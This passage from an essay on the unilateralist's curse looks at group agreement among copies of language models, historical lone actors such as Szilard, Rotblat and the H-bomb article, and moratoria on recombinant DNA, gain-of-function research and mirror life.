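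Copies of GPT-4o started with no preference between the words "White" and "African". They settled on "African" in 63% of runs in a small population and in every run in a very large one. Other groups reversed the individual's preference. A single copy of Llama 3.1 leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

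Choosing a word to match a partner is very different from judging a risk, since either word is fine as long as everyone agrees. But the result is a reason for caution about letting copies of a model discuss a decision before they vote, because their agreement may come from the way they influence one another. A larger group might agree more reliably without being any more likely to be right. It would be safer to collect each copy's judgment before any discussion, and to include other models, which do not always favor the same option. For example, when the words were "her" and "his", populations of two of the models settled on "her" and populations of the other two settled on "his".

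The two-box game would be easy to adapt for AI agents. Researchers could give each copy of a model its own hint, tell it how many others are playing and test whether it requires more certainty in a group of fifty than in a group of three. They could then repeat the game, giving every copy the same hint, so that any disagreement would come from randomness in the model's answers.

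## Lone actors in the historical record

Unlike an experimenter who knows which box holds the reward in a laboratory game, historians have to judge whether a step was a mistake without seeing what would have happened if nobody had taken it. They also have to find out who else could have taken the step, and whether those people held back because they thought it was harmful or for some other reason. Bostrom and colleagues offer several historical cases as examples of the unilateralist's curse, and their critics offer others in which a lone actor did a great deal of good.

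### Nuclear fission

By January 1939 physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction could follow, which could be used to generate power or make a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about such reactions since 1933. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, used letters and interviews to reconstruct how Szilard tried to keep the crucial measurements out of print.

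In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was studying fission. He said that physicists in New York might decide that nobody should publish on the subject, and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Paris. He mentioned his own fission research but said nothing about secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French group published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

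Columbia's physicists had found the same thing. Szilard wanted to withhold the results, while Fermi thought scientists had a basic duty to publish. But Fermi said he would accept the majority's wishes and asked the journal to delay the papers. When news of the French publication arrived, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, and a chain reaction depended on that number.

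Szilard and his friends then recruited widely. A group in Washington agreed to hold back, and two leading British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr went along even though he doubted that a bomb was practical or that secrecy would work. Under the plan, scientists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Joliot-Curie's group refused, and on 22 April it published an estimate of the number of neutrons. By then Columbia had given up and asked the journal to print its papers too.

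*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* attributes Joliot-Curie's refusal to a single letter that had already been published. Weart found other reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science and expected nuclear power to arrive long before any bomb. His group feared that rivals would publish first, which would make it harder to raise money. They also doubted that everyone would obey a pact that seemed to come from two refugees, and a mistaken news report suggested that the most important facts were already leaking out in America.

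This only partly fits the basic model. Fermi and Bohr also thought a bomb was unlikely, so Joliot-Curie was not unusually optimistic about the danger. He differed from them mainly in refusing to defer, and his wish to be first made the dispute partly a race. His group also believed that scientists everywhere were working on the same question, but according to Weart, only Columbia was running a similar experiment. Someone who overestimates the number of rivals can easily decide that holding back is pointless.

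The French estimate convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. One of them warned the British government, and three others wrote to ministries in Germany. Weart concludes that Szilard's effort came "within an inch of success" and "failed disastrously". It is hard to judge how much harm the failure did. Germany never built a bomb, and the discovery of fission was already public, so a successful pact might only have delayed research on both sides.

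#### The second attempt

Szilard kept pressing for secrecy after the war began. In February 1940 he asked a journal to hold back his own paper on how to build a reactor. Later that spring George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked Fermi to keep secret a measurement showing that a common material would work in reactors. Fermi had lost his temper when Szilard suggested this, but he agreed to Pegram's request. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to a much rarer material, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

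The American government left decisions about publication to the scientists. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published another sensitive result because they had not noticed its connection to fission, not because they were unusually optimistic about the risks of publishing. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, win support for a committee to read papers on fission before journals printed them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled what American scientists published on the subject.

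Breit's plan was much like Szilard's, but the National Academy of Sciences backed it, and German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier. Breit also expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and a note crediting the authors' public spirit. Szilard had gone further and suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications. Both men understood that scientists are more likely to defer if they lose less by doing so.

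#### Joseph Rotblat

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in Warsaw, also realised in February 1939 that fission might make a bomb possible. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls trying to put the idea out of his mind because he did not think scientists should work on weapons of mass destruction. But he feared that German scientists would have fewer scruples. When Germany invaded Poland, he decided that Britain needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one.

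Bostrom and colleagues write that Rotblat "unilaterally triggered" the British bomb project by confiding in colleagues. That probably overstates his influence. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, says that Rotblat told his professor in Warsaw in August 1939, and then James Chadwick in Liverpool. By then another physicist had warned the British government because of the French results. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, credits the start of the wartime programme to a paper that two refugees in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote in early 1940. Several people raised the alarm separately, so Britain would probably have started a project even if Rotblat had stayed silent.

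Rotblat also may not have made the kind of mistake the model describes. He changed his mind because his country had just fallen to Germany, whose scientists might be building a bomb. He later concluded that his fear of a German bomb had been groundless, but he could not have known that in 1939.

Rotblat joined the American bomb project at Los Alamos in 1944 and resigned at the end of that year, after learning that Germany had given up its own bomb project. In an essay extracted in *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that many colleagues had joined for the same reason but stayed, most often because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would end the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Brown calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than Rotblat's own account, though no less noble. The project continued without him. One physicist could not stop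 a weapons programme by leaving it, although one could make a secret public by publishing it.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979, *The Progressive*, a small American magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The editors thought secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons. Bostrom and colleagues point out that only a few governments seem to have known the mechanism, and that each had decided not to reveal it. But those governments wanted to protect a military advantage, so their silence is weak evidence that secrecy was good for the world.

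A better comparison is with scientists who could have worked out the mechanism and published it, of whom there may have been many. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources, and *The United States vs. The Progressive* quotes experts who thought an independent panel might well conclude that competent scientists in many countries could do the same. Nobody seems to have asked how many had considered publishing, or why they had not done so.

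The government asked a federal court to stop the magazine from publishing the article. The Press, in *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), reported that Judge Robert Warren first proposed a panel of journalists and scientists to mediate over what to cut. The magazine's editors and lawyers unanimously refused, saying that press freedom was not negotiable. Warren then banned the article. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, he accepted that a wrong decision against the magazine would seriously infringe press freedom, but thought that a wrong decision in its favor "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Sah and Stiglitz's model similarly implies that if one mistake would be far worse than the other, the riskier choice should need more approval.

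The ban did not last. Physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The government classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen, explained the mechanism in a letter to another senator. The government dropped its case a day after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published Hansen's letter in full, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. Morland's article came out that November.

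One magazine initially wanted to publish, but by the end several newspapers had published similar material or were threatening to, some of them probably because the government had tried to stop the magazine. Blocking one actor can therefore make things worse if it prompts others to act.

Whether the article did any harm is uncertain. According to a letter to the editor in Western Washington University's *Does Censorship Make Us Safer?*, there is no evidence that anyone built a bomb because of it. But a country that had used the article would be unlikely to say so. If the mechanism was available in libraries, the article probably mattered less than either side believed. Bostrom and colleagues write that it may be too soon to say whether the magazine or Rotblat made the wrong choice.

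### Horsepox

In January 2018 Ryan Noyce and David Evans published a paper describing how they had made horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not make people ill. A vaccination campaign had wiped out smallpox, an often deadly disease, by 1980, and the virus now officially exists in only two places, one in the United States and one in Russia. Critics feared the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox.

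Lewis (2018) asked in *Horsepox synthesis* whether the synthesis was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He imagined one scientist out of 100 deciding to pursue research that ought to be left alone. If each of 100 scientists independently has a 1% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%.

To tell whether the horsepox synthesis was an example of the unilateralist's curse, we would need to know how many others had considered making a similar virus and decided against it. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) argues that experts already knew the synthesis was possible, since other scientists had assembled far larger genomes. But some of those experts may have refrained only because they had no use for horsepox.

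Evans's sponsor was Seth Lederman, a pharmaceutical executive who wanted horsepox to develop a safer smallpox vaccine (KPBS, 2018). DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall note in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus* that a successful vaccine could qualify for government incentives. A safer vaccine would benefit the public, but the company also stood to gain, so the case does not meet the model's assumption that everyone acts only for the common good.

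The experiment and its publication were separate decisions. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), Evans described the work at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016, and the company announced it the following March. Two leading journals rejected the paper before a third accepted it. If the first two rejected it because of its risks, rather than for lack of scientific interest, the journals were in a unilateralist situation. If each journal has a 15.9% chance of wrongly accepting a harmful paper, an author who can try three of them has a 40% chance of getting it published. A shared record of papers rejected for safety reasons would at least let the third editor know what the first two had decided.

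Experts disagreed about how much the paper mattered. DiEuliis and colleagues concluded that this kind of work would remain technically difficult even after publication, which would limit misuse by some groups. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, wrote that their result shows "no viral pathogen is likely beyond the reach of synthetic biology", a statement that critics could also cite. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* focuses less on the experiment than on the news coverage, which explained to a wide audience something that few people outside the field would have worked out for themselves. This is an *information hazard*, a risk of harm from spreading true information.

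A longer-term worry is that legitimate research will make the methods routine, so that many more laboratories can use them and any one of them could make a mistake. Attention had faded by January 2020, when the company announced that it had made a second relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020) observed in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that nobody seemed to take note.

Smallpox has not returned, but this is weak evidence that publishing was safe. If 50 such publications each carried a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe, there would be a 61% chance that none of them did. Each might still not be worth the risk if the catastrophe were large enough.

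### Ellsberg and other dissenters

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret government study of the Vietnam War that showed how badly the war was going. Many people had clearance to read the study, and most of them presumably did not think leaking it would serve the common good. Bostrom and colleagues admit that if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among these people, he would have had to keep quiet, and that this might seem a bad result.

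They suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider vote, since many outsiders might have wanted him to release the papers. This is reasonable, because the war affected the public far more than it affected the officials with clearance. But an actor who can choose the voters can usually find a group that agrees with him. *The Progressive* could have appealed to its readers, and Joliot-Curie to physicists who believed in open science. People need to settle who votes before anyone knows how each group would answer.

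More importantly, the officials' silence was poor evidence against Ellsberg's decision to leak, because they had other reasons to stay silent even if they privately thought the public should know. Some had helped make the policies that the papers exposed, and all of them risked their careers and possibly prison if they leaked.

David Hornbein, in a forum post critical of the paper, lists several other people who did good by acting alone. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Oskar Schindler saved Jews from the Nazis, Harriet Tubman led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis tried to persuade doctors to wash their hands. In an early version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues raised Galileo as another difficult case, since their principle might imply that he should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting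 the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. They left him out of the 2016 version.

Lone actors such as Schindler, Tubman and Semmelweis deserve their reputations, but most of their cases have little to do with the unilateralist's curse. Schindler and Tubman opposed people whose aims were evil, so they had no shared goal to misjudge. A vote that included the people they rescued would also have looked very different from one among those in power. Semmelweis did share a goal with the doctors who rejected his advice, but any hospital could try hand-washing and stop if it did not work.

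Petrov's case arguably supports caution. The irreversible step would have been a Soviet missile launch, which he made less likely. His role resembled one level of Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, in which a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. This arrangement is sensible when a mistaken launch could kill millions of people. However, if the reported missiles had been real, his decision could have delayed the Soviet response, so he too was taking a risk on behalf of others.

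### Whether lone action has mostly done good

Hornbein's broader argument does not depend on every example fitting the model. He thinks that in most areas acting alone does much more good than harm, and that people already face strong pressure not to. They want to fit in, they are loyal to their friends, and dissenters can lose their funding, their jobs or their freedom. A general principle of conformity would add to this pressure. He would prefer that people who want to stop something explain the specific harm they expect.

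Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" from history that following their principle of conformity universally would have done more good than harm. They note that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom institutions tried to suppress.

The first reply is that people may remember successes better than failures. Suppose that 100 people act alone. Ten of them do good worth 20 each, and the other 90 do harm worth 3 each, for a net loss of 70. If historians record every success but only one failure in ten, the record will contain ten successes and nine failures, for an apparent net gain of 173. Someone who relied on that record would conclude that more people should act alone.

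This reply shows that the remembered cases are unreliable, but not that lone action has done harm overall. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the successes may have been rarer than the failures but had larger effects. If each of the 90 failures had done only 1 unit of harm, the 100 actions would have produced a net gain of 110 units.

They also reply that the curse could be real and still have done good, if it offset an excessive fear of acting alone. Scholars in past centuries may have been so deferential to authority that a bias towards action brought them closer to the right level of deference. In the earlier model of four actors, for example, suppose fear of punishment already makes each actor require an estimated value above 1. That is the best threshold for a group of their size, and it gains them an average of 0.33 per initiative. If they become more cautious and require an estimate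 above 2, the gain falls to 0.23, which is about what four naive actors would achieve.

The right amount of deference depends on how much pressure people already face to conform. Bostrom and colleagues think this pressure has weakened in science, which now rewards originality and being first. The fission case supports their view, since Joliot-Curie's group feared losing credit and money if it stayed silent. An official thinking of leaking documents usually faces strong pressure to stay silent, so telling scientists and officials to be equally cautious would make little sense.

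Hornbein makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but argues that people there already understand the dangers and that well-meaning lone actors are at most a small part of the problem. The events of 1939 are strong evidence against this. Bohr and Fermi, two of the best physicists then alive, underestimated the danger. Joliot-Curie meant well, and his group's paper helped start government research in at least two countries. Szilard described a specific harm, as Hornbein recommends, but failed because one group remained unconvinced.

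People also disagree about whether history is a good guide to new technology. If the inventor of the machine gun had held back, someone else would probably have invented it a little later, so the decision mostly affected timing. A technology that could destroy civilisation is different, because nobody could correct the mistake if it did. Sceptics point out that people in every age have thought their inventions were uniquely dangerous. They may be right about most inventions, but a long record of mistakes that civilisation survived is weak evidence about how often a fatal one will occur.

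### How much institutions already do

Armstrong gives a different reason for thinking the curse has done limited damage. He trusts institutions to handle most cases because courts, markets and universities set people with opposing interests against each other, so the outcome need not depend on one person's overestimate. He makes exceptions for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies.

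Armstrong illustrates the risk of rare disasters with research that gives flu viruses dangerous new abilities. When critics challenged the work, the researchers relied on internal reviews, colleagues with similar priorities and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. These usual defenses work well enough for ordinary research, but Armstrong objects that nobody designed them for a small chance of an enormous accident. He also thinks large technology companies should be more careful than small ones, because they can release a product to so many people at once that governments may struggle to reverse the release.

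Fission in 1939 fits this account well. It was a new technology with a potentially extreme risk, and the physicists had no institution to turn to. Once Breit's committee existed, physicists no longer had to judge each paper alone. Horsepox also fits, although the researchers had journals and an international health body that could have objected.

The hydrogen bomb article is harder for Armstrong to explain. The secret came out even though the United States had a law against revealing such information, a court willing to enforce it and a judge who tried to find a compromise. The Pentagon Papers raise another difficulty, because the institution that controlled the documents was also hiding its own failures. Armstrong allows for this, writing that individuals need to take more responsibility themselves where regulation has a known flaw, such as corruption. Ellsberg did so by breaking the rules,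 whereas most of Armstrong's examples involve being more careful.

### What a fair test would need

Both sides have mostly argued from famous cases. A fair test would start with a list of irreversible steps that people seriously considered, including those nobody took, compiled without looking at how they turned out. The steps nobody took are hard to find because people rarely record a decision to do nothing, but withheld papers, journal rejections and safety committee minutes would be good places to look. Historians know about Szilard's unpublished reactor paper, for example, because his letters survived.

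For each step, researchers would then need to know what the people who could have taken it believed, and why any of them held back. If twenty people could have acted but only two had thought about it, the other eighteen should not count as objectors. Researchers would also have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Columbia's physicists had already submitted their papers when the French group first published, so without Szilard's campaign much of the same information would have come out within weeks.

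A historical test of the principle of conformity should compare lone action with a group decision, since the principle allows bold steps that most of the group supports. A case is relevant only if the majority would have refused the step. It then counts against the principle if the step did good and in favour if it did harm, and should be weighted by how much good or harm followed.

The table applies part of this test to five of the cases.

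| Case | Did those able to act share a goal? | Could anyone undo the step? | Would most of them have refused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission measurements, 1939 | Largely, though credit and funding also mattered | No | Probably, by early April |
| Hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | No, governments were protecting their own secrets | No | Unknown |
| Horsepox paper, 2018 | Partly, but a company stood to profit | No | Unknown |
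| Pentagon Papers, 1971 | Doubtful, since some had made the policies exposed | No | Probably |
| Semmelweis's hand-washing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fission case fits the unilateralist's curse better than the others, including the Australian rabbits, because letters show that other people considered the same step and agreed to hold back. The horsepox case could be as good an example if someone found laboratories that had rejected the idea as too dangerous. The hydrogen bomb article and the Pentagon Papers involved unilateral acts, but were mainly conflicts over who should control information.

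In January 1939, Szilard was almost alone in wanting to keep fission research secret, and a vote would probably have favoured publication. By early April, most of the physicists he had approached were willing to delay publication. They mainly thought that, with war approaching, a delay was a minor sacrifice in case Szilard was right, though few were convinced that a bomb was likely.

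## Moratoria in the life sciences

A *moratorium* is an agreement to stop a kind of work until the group reaches a decision or meets some condition. Joining one is easier than accepting defeat in a vote, because nobody has to give up the work for good. Even so, the physicists of 1939 could not agree to delay a few papers. According to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists tried nothing similar until 1974, when a group of biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments. Everyone seems to have complied.

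### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, known as *recombinant DNA*, inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University and one of the first to do this work, planned in 1971 to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in some rodents into a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put off the experiment, although nobody could have stopped him.

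The method soon became easier, so one laboratory's caution no longer gave much protection. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes the reaction to an experiment in which John Morrow and colleagues copied frog genes in bacteria. Scientists feared that similar work could let genes for cancer or drug resistance cross between species and escape from the laboratory. Entrepreneurs also took an interest, and in November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method.

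The president of the National Academy of Sciences had asked for advice on the hazards of recombinant DNA. In April 1974 Paul Berg met seven other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss the request, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Their open letter, which *Science* published on 26 July, called for a halt to two kinds of experiment until an international conference could assess the hazards: those with animal tumour viruses, and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

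Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so a secret breach is possible. But an academic would have gained little from a forbidden experiment without publishing it, which would have revealed the breach. Scientists also depended on one another for materials. Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, had developed one of the most useful tools for copying DNA in bacteria, and he asked recipients to promise not to use it for the riskiest experiments.

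In February 1975 about 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with lawyers and journalists. The scientists agreed that most recombinant DNA research should resume, with precautions that matched the likely hazard. The riskier experiments would need specially built laboratories or weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. They judged a few experiments too dangerous to do at all for the time being. Only a handful voted against the provisional statement. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences approved the final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), that May.

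The halt had lasted seven months. Scientists who thought the danger was exaggerated could accept the outcome because it let them get back to work, and the more cautious ones got new safeguards.

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines. Institutions must still follow them to receive NIH funding (NIH, 2026). In August 2026 the agency announced a proposal to replace them that would also cover natural pathogens and toxins (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

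Scientists followed the guidelines less completely than they had followed the halt. By 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, was competing with strong rivals to copy the gene for insulin, which could lead to a commercial product. That year the group used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified as safe. The scientists said they had destroyed the material and started again with an approved version.

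### Two pauses in bird flu research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made the bird flu virus H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. The teams wanted to know which changes in wild viruses should cause alarm. Critics feared an accident or deliberate misuse. Such work is called *gain-of-function* research because it gives an infectious agent new or stronger abilities.

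In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would pause this research for 60 days. Few laboratories had the facilities for it, and the signatories ran many of the leading ones. The pause lasted a year, with no known breaches. The researchers ended it when they decided that governments and the World Health Organization had had enough time to review the matter. They advised colleagues not to restart in countries that had not yet settled their rules, including the United States.

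However, the researchers had paused only new experiments. They could still publish their earlier results, which nobody could reverse. An American advisory board first recommended that journals leave out the methods, then changed its mind, and journals published both papers in full in mid-2012, during the pause.

The next pause began in October 2014. After accidents with anthrax and flu viruses at a federal agency, the US government stopped funding new gain-of-function research on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. It also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever funded it. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but NIH later exempted about half of them. It ended in December 2017, when the government set up a special review for the riskiest proposals. By 2019 the reviewers had approved new work by both of the original bird flu teams, but the government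 published neither the reviewers' names nor their reasoning.

A funder can easily stop a project that plainly falls under a pause, but borderline cases are harder. In 2016 NIH questioned whether the pause covered a bat coronavirus project run by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance with partners in Wuhan. It let the work continue on condition that the researchers stop and report if an altered virus grew much faster than the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report a worrying result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said that the viruses in the project were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have become it.

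The pause also covered only federal funding for research on certain viruses. A Canadian laboratory synthesized horsepox virus with private funding during the same period.

### American rules since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Two days later, in its *Implementation Update*, NIH stopped accepting applications for such work and told scientists to check their own projects for it. A second notice, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), followed in June. The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH would end support for these projects in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest until a new policy was in force.

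The order had promised that policy within a few months. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a policy and described signs that NIH was still funding risky research on viruses. The policy came out on 20 July 2026.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that is capable of seriously harming society and has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent easier to spread, making it harder to treat or recreating an extinct one. If a project has only the potential to meet these criteria, a single independent body must review it before an agency can fund it.

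ASPR, the government's preparedness agency, calls this "a single, clear standard" in its summary of the policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. But according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who favour tighter regulation think the wording is vague enough to cause more confusion.

Vague wording matters a great deal because scientists first classify their own projects. Suppose 50 scientists propose work that meets the definition, and each has a 15.9% chance of honestly concluding that it does not. The scientists who most underestimated the risk would then submit about eight dangerous projects with written assurances that the work is harmless. The review body may audit up to a quarter of these assurances each year, enough to catch about two of the eight. Universities and funding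 agencies must also check each proposal, but they may repeat some of the same mistakes if they find the definition just as confusing.

The penalties give scientists and institutions good reason to be careful. Those that break the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The government may also treat one scientist's violation as a violation by the whole university, so colleagues outside the project have a stake in stopping it.

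Privately funded research is still the largest gap. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all such research would take a new law. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must report privately funded work of this kind every year, but the government only encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar checks. The ban also leaves out purely computational work, even work meant to design new biological agents, unless a country or entity of concern is involved.

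Projects that NIH had already flagged stay on hold until the agency issues its own instructions and the review body exists, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The instructions were due in mid-November 2026, but a week later Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still described the projects as paused. By then the suspension had lasted about a year and a half, more than twice as long as the recombinant DNA halt. Unlike the ban on the most dangerous work, which has no end date, the suspension should end once the new system is working.

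### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, which could be useful in medicine. A *mirror organism*, such as a bacterium, would consist entirely of reversed molecules. Immune systems might not recognise it and predators might not be able to digest it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

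Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, describes mirror organisms as strictly hypothetical, but adds that preventing them is proving harder than one might expect.

In December 2024 a group of scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*. According to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, there were 38 of them, and some had been working towards a mirror cell themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up that work. The group thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. It recommended that nobody create them without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts.

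Some of the scientists closest to being able to make a mirror cell studied the risks and changed their minds about making one. This is unusual, because people who are able to carry out a project usually support it. The scientists' opposition is much stronger evidence of the danger than the same opinion from people who never wanted a mirror cell. They also spoke up before anyone had built a career or a company on the finished product.

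Two meetings in 2025 widened support for restricting mirror life. Participants at a conference at Asilomar, fifty years after the first recombinant DNA rules, signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted the second conference that June, and *Paris Conference on Risks from Mirror Life* (2025) contains the proceedings. By October, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), hundreds of scientists, ethicists, security experts and others backed the call for safeguards, but governments had not yet made firm commitments.

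Some funders did very little in response to the warning about mirror biology. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, added the field to its guidance on research that could be misused. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told The Biologist he was disappointed that the warning had not led to an immediate moratorium. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reported that scientists were still pressing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions in June 2026.

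The American policy of July 2026 is a firmer step, because a footnote bars federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. But the policy doesn't bind private companies or other governments, and there is still no formal worldwide moratorium, only a broad agreement among scientists. Nobody is known to have broken that agreement, though almost nobody has the ability to do so yet.

It is harder to decide how far short of a whole organism research should stop. Each mirror molecule may be harmless and useful, but it could also make it easier for someone else to build a mirror organism. Restricting this intermediate work would limit the number of laboratories able to build one, and so the risk that any of them does, but it would also prevent some beneficial research.

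### What makes a halt hold

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Bird flu, 2012–13 | US funding pause, 2014–17 | US suspension since 2025 | Mirror life since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could act | A growing number of biology laboratories | A few high-security laboratories | Laboratories studying three kinds of virus | Laboratories studying many pathogens | Nobody yet |
| Who agreed | Scientists, after an open letter | 39 researchers | The US government | The US government | Many scientists, informally |
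| Who was consulted | Mostly scientists | Scientists, then governments | Advisers and scientists | Federal agencies | Scientists, ethicists and policymakers |
| How a breach would show | Publications | Publications | Grant reports | Self-reports and audits | Publications and grant applications |
| What ended it | New safety rules | The researchers' decision | A new review process | Still in force | Still in force |
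| Known breaches | None | None | One disputed case | Disputed | None |

A moratorium is easier to maintain in a small field because every laboratory has to comply. If each laboratory independently has a 95% chance of respecting a halt, the chance that all of them do is 77% with five laboratories but only 13% with forty. The bird flu researchers could reach most of the relevant people with one letter. In 1974 the number of laboratories was already growing quickly, and that year's halt might have been much harder to organise two years later.

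A halt's length matters in the same way. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 1% chance per month of breaking a halt. The chance that all ten comply is 49% over seven months, but less than 3% over three years. Scientists may also lose patience over time, especially if the end date keeps moving. Berg's group promised a conference, and it took place. That gave scientists who disliked the halt a date to wait for and somewhere to argue their case.

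Shared funders make it easier to keep a long halt going. Scientists who defy NIH may lose their laboratories, which is a stronger deterrent than losing some friends by defying colleagues. A funder can also stop everyone it supports at once, so those who comply don't fall behind rivals with the same funder. This removes much of the pressure that led Joliot-Curie to publish in 1939, but only among scientists who need that funder, and it may push the work towards people who don't.

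Companies are harder to monitor than universities. An academic usually has to publish to benefit from an experiment, whereas a company can keep the result secret and sell a product. Recombinant DNA became a business only after the halt was over. If the letter had come out in 1980, when investors were waiting for returns, it would probably have met much more resistance.

Career concerns can give researchers a reason to break a moratorium. A young researcher whose only project is on hold loses far more than a senior one with several others. The 1974 moratorium covered only some experiments, so most biologists still had plenty to do. For a broad or long halt, Szilard's idea of paying young physicists who gave up publications would be more suitable than an appeal to conscience alone.

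Differences between countries are the hardest obstacle to overcome. In 2013, bird flu researchers in some countries could resume their work while those in the United States had to wait, so waiting meant falling behind. The problem is worse with *gene drives*, which Bostrom and colleagues give as another example of a unilateralist situation. These engineered genes pass to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of half, so they can spread through a wild population. They might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, so a country with many malaria deaths has much more to lose by waiting than one with none. They could also cross borders and reduce genetic diversity. Campaigners asked for an international moratorium on releasing them, but in 2018 the countries in the UN biodiversity convention settled on assessing each case separately.

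### Whether the public had a say

An old complaint about Asilomar is that scientists decided what risks everybody else should run. People who lived near the laboratories had no vote, and The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar*, a look back after 25 years, describes those who attended as an "elite group". The organisers also limited the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

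In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents, most of them without scientific training, studied the question. After several months the board recommended that the work go ahead with a few safeguards beyond those NIH required, and the council agreed. This is fairly good evidence against the fear that ordinary people would ban whatever they did not understand.

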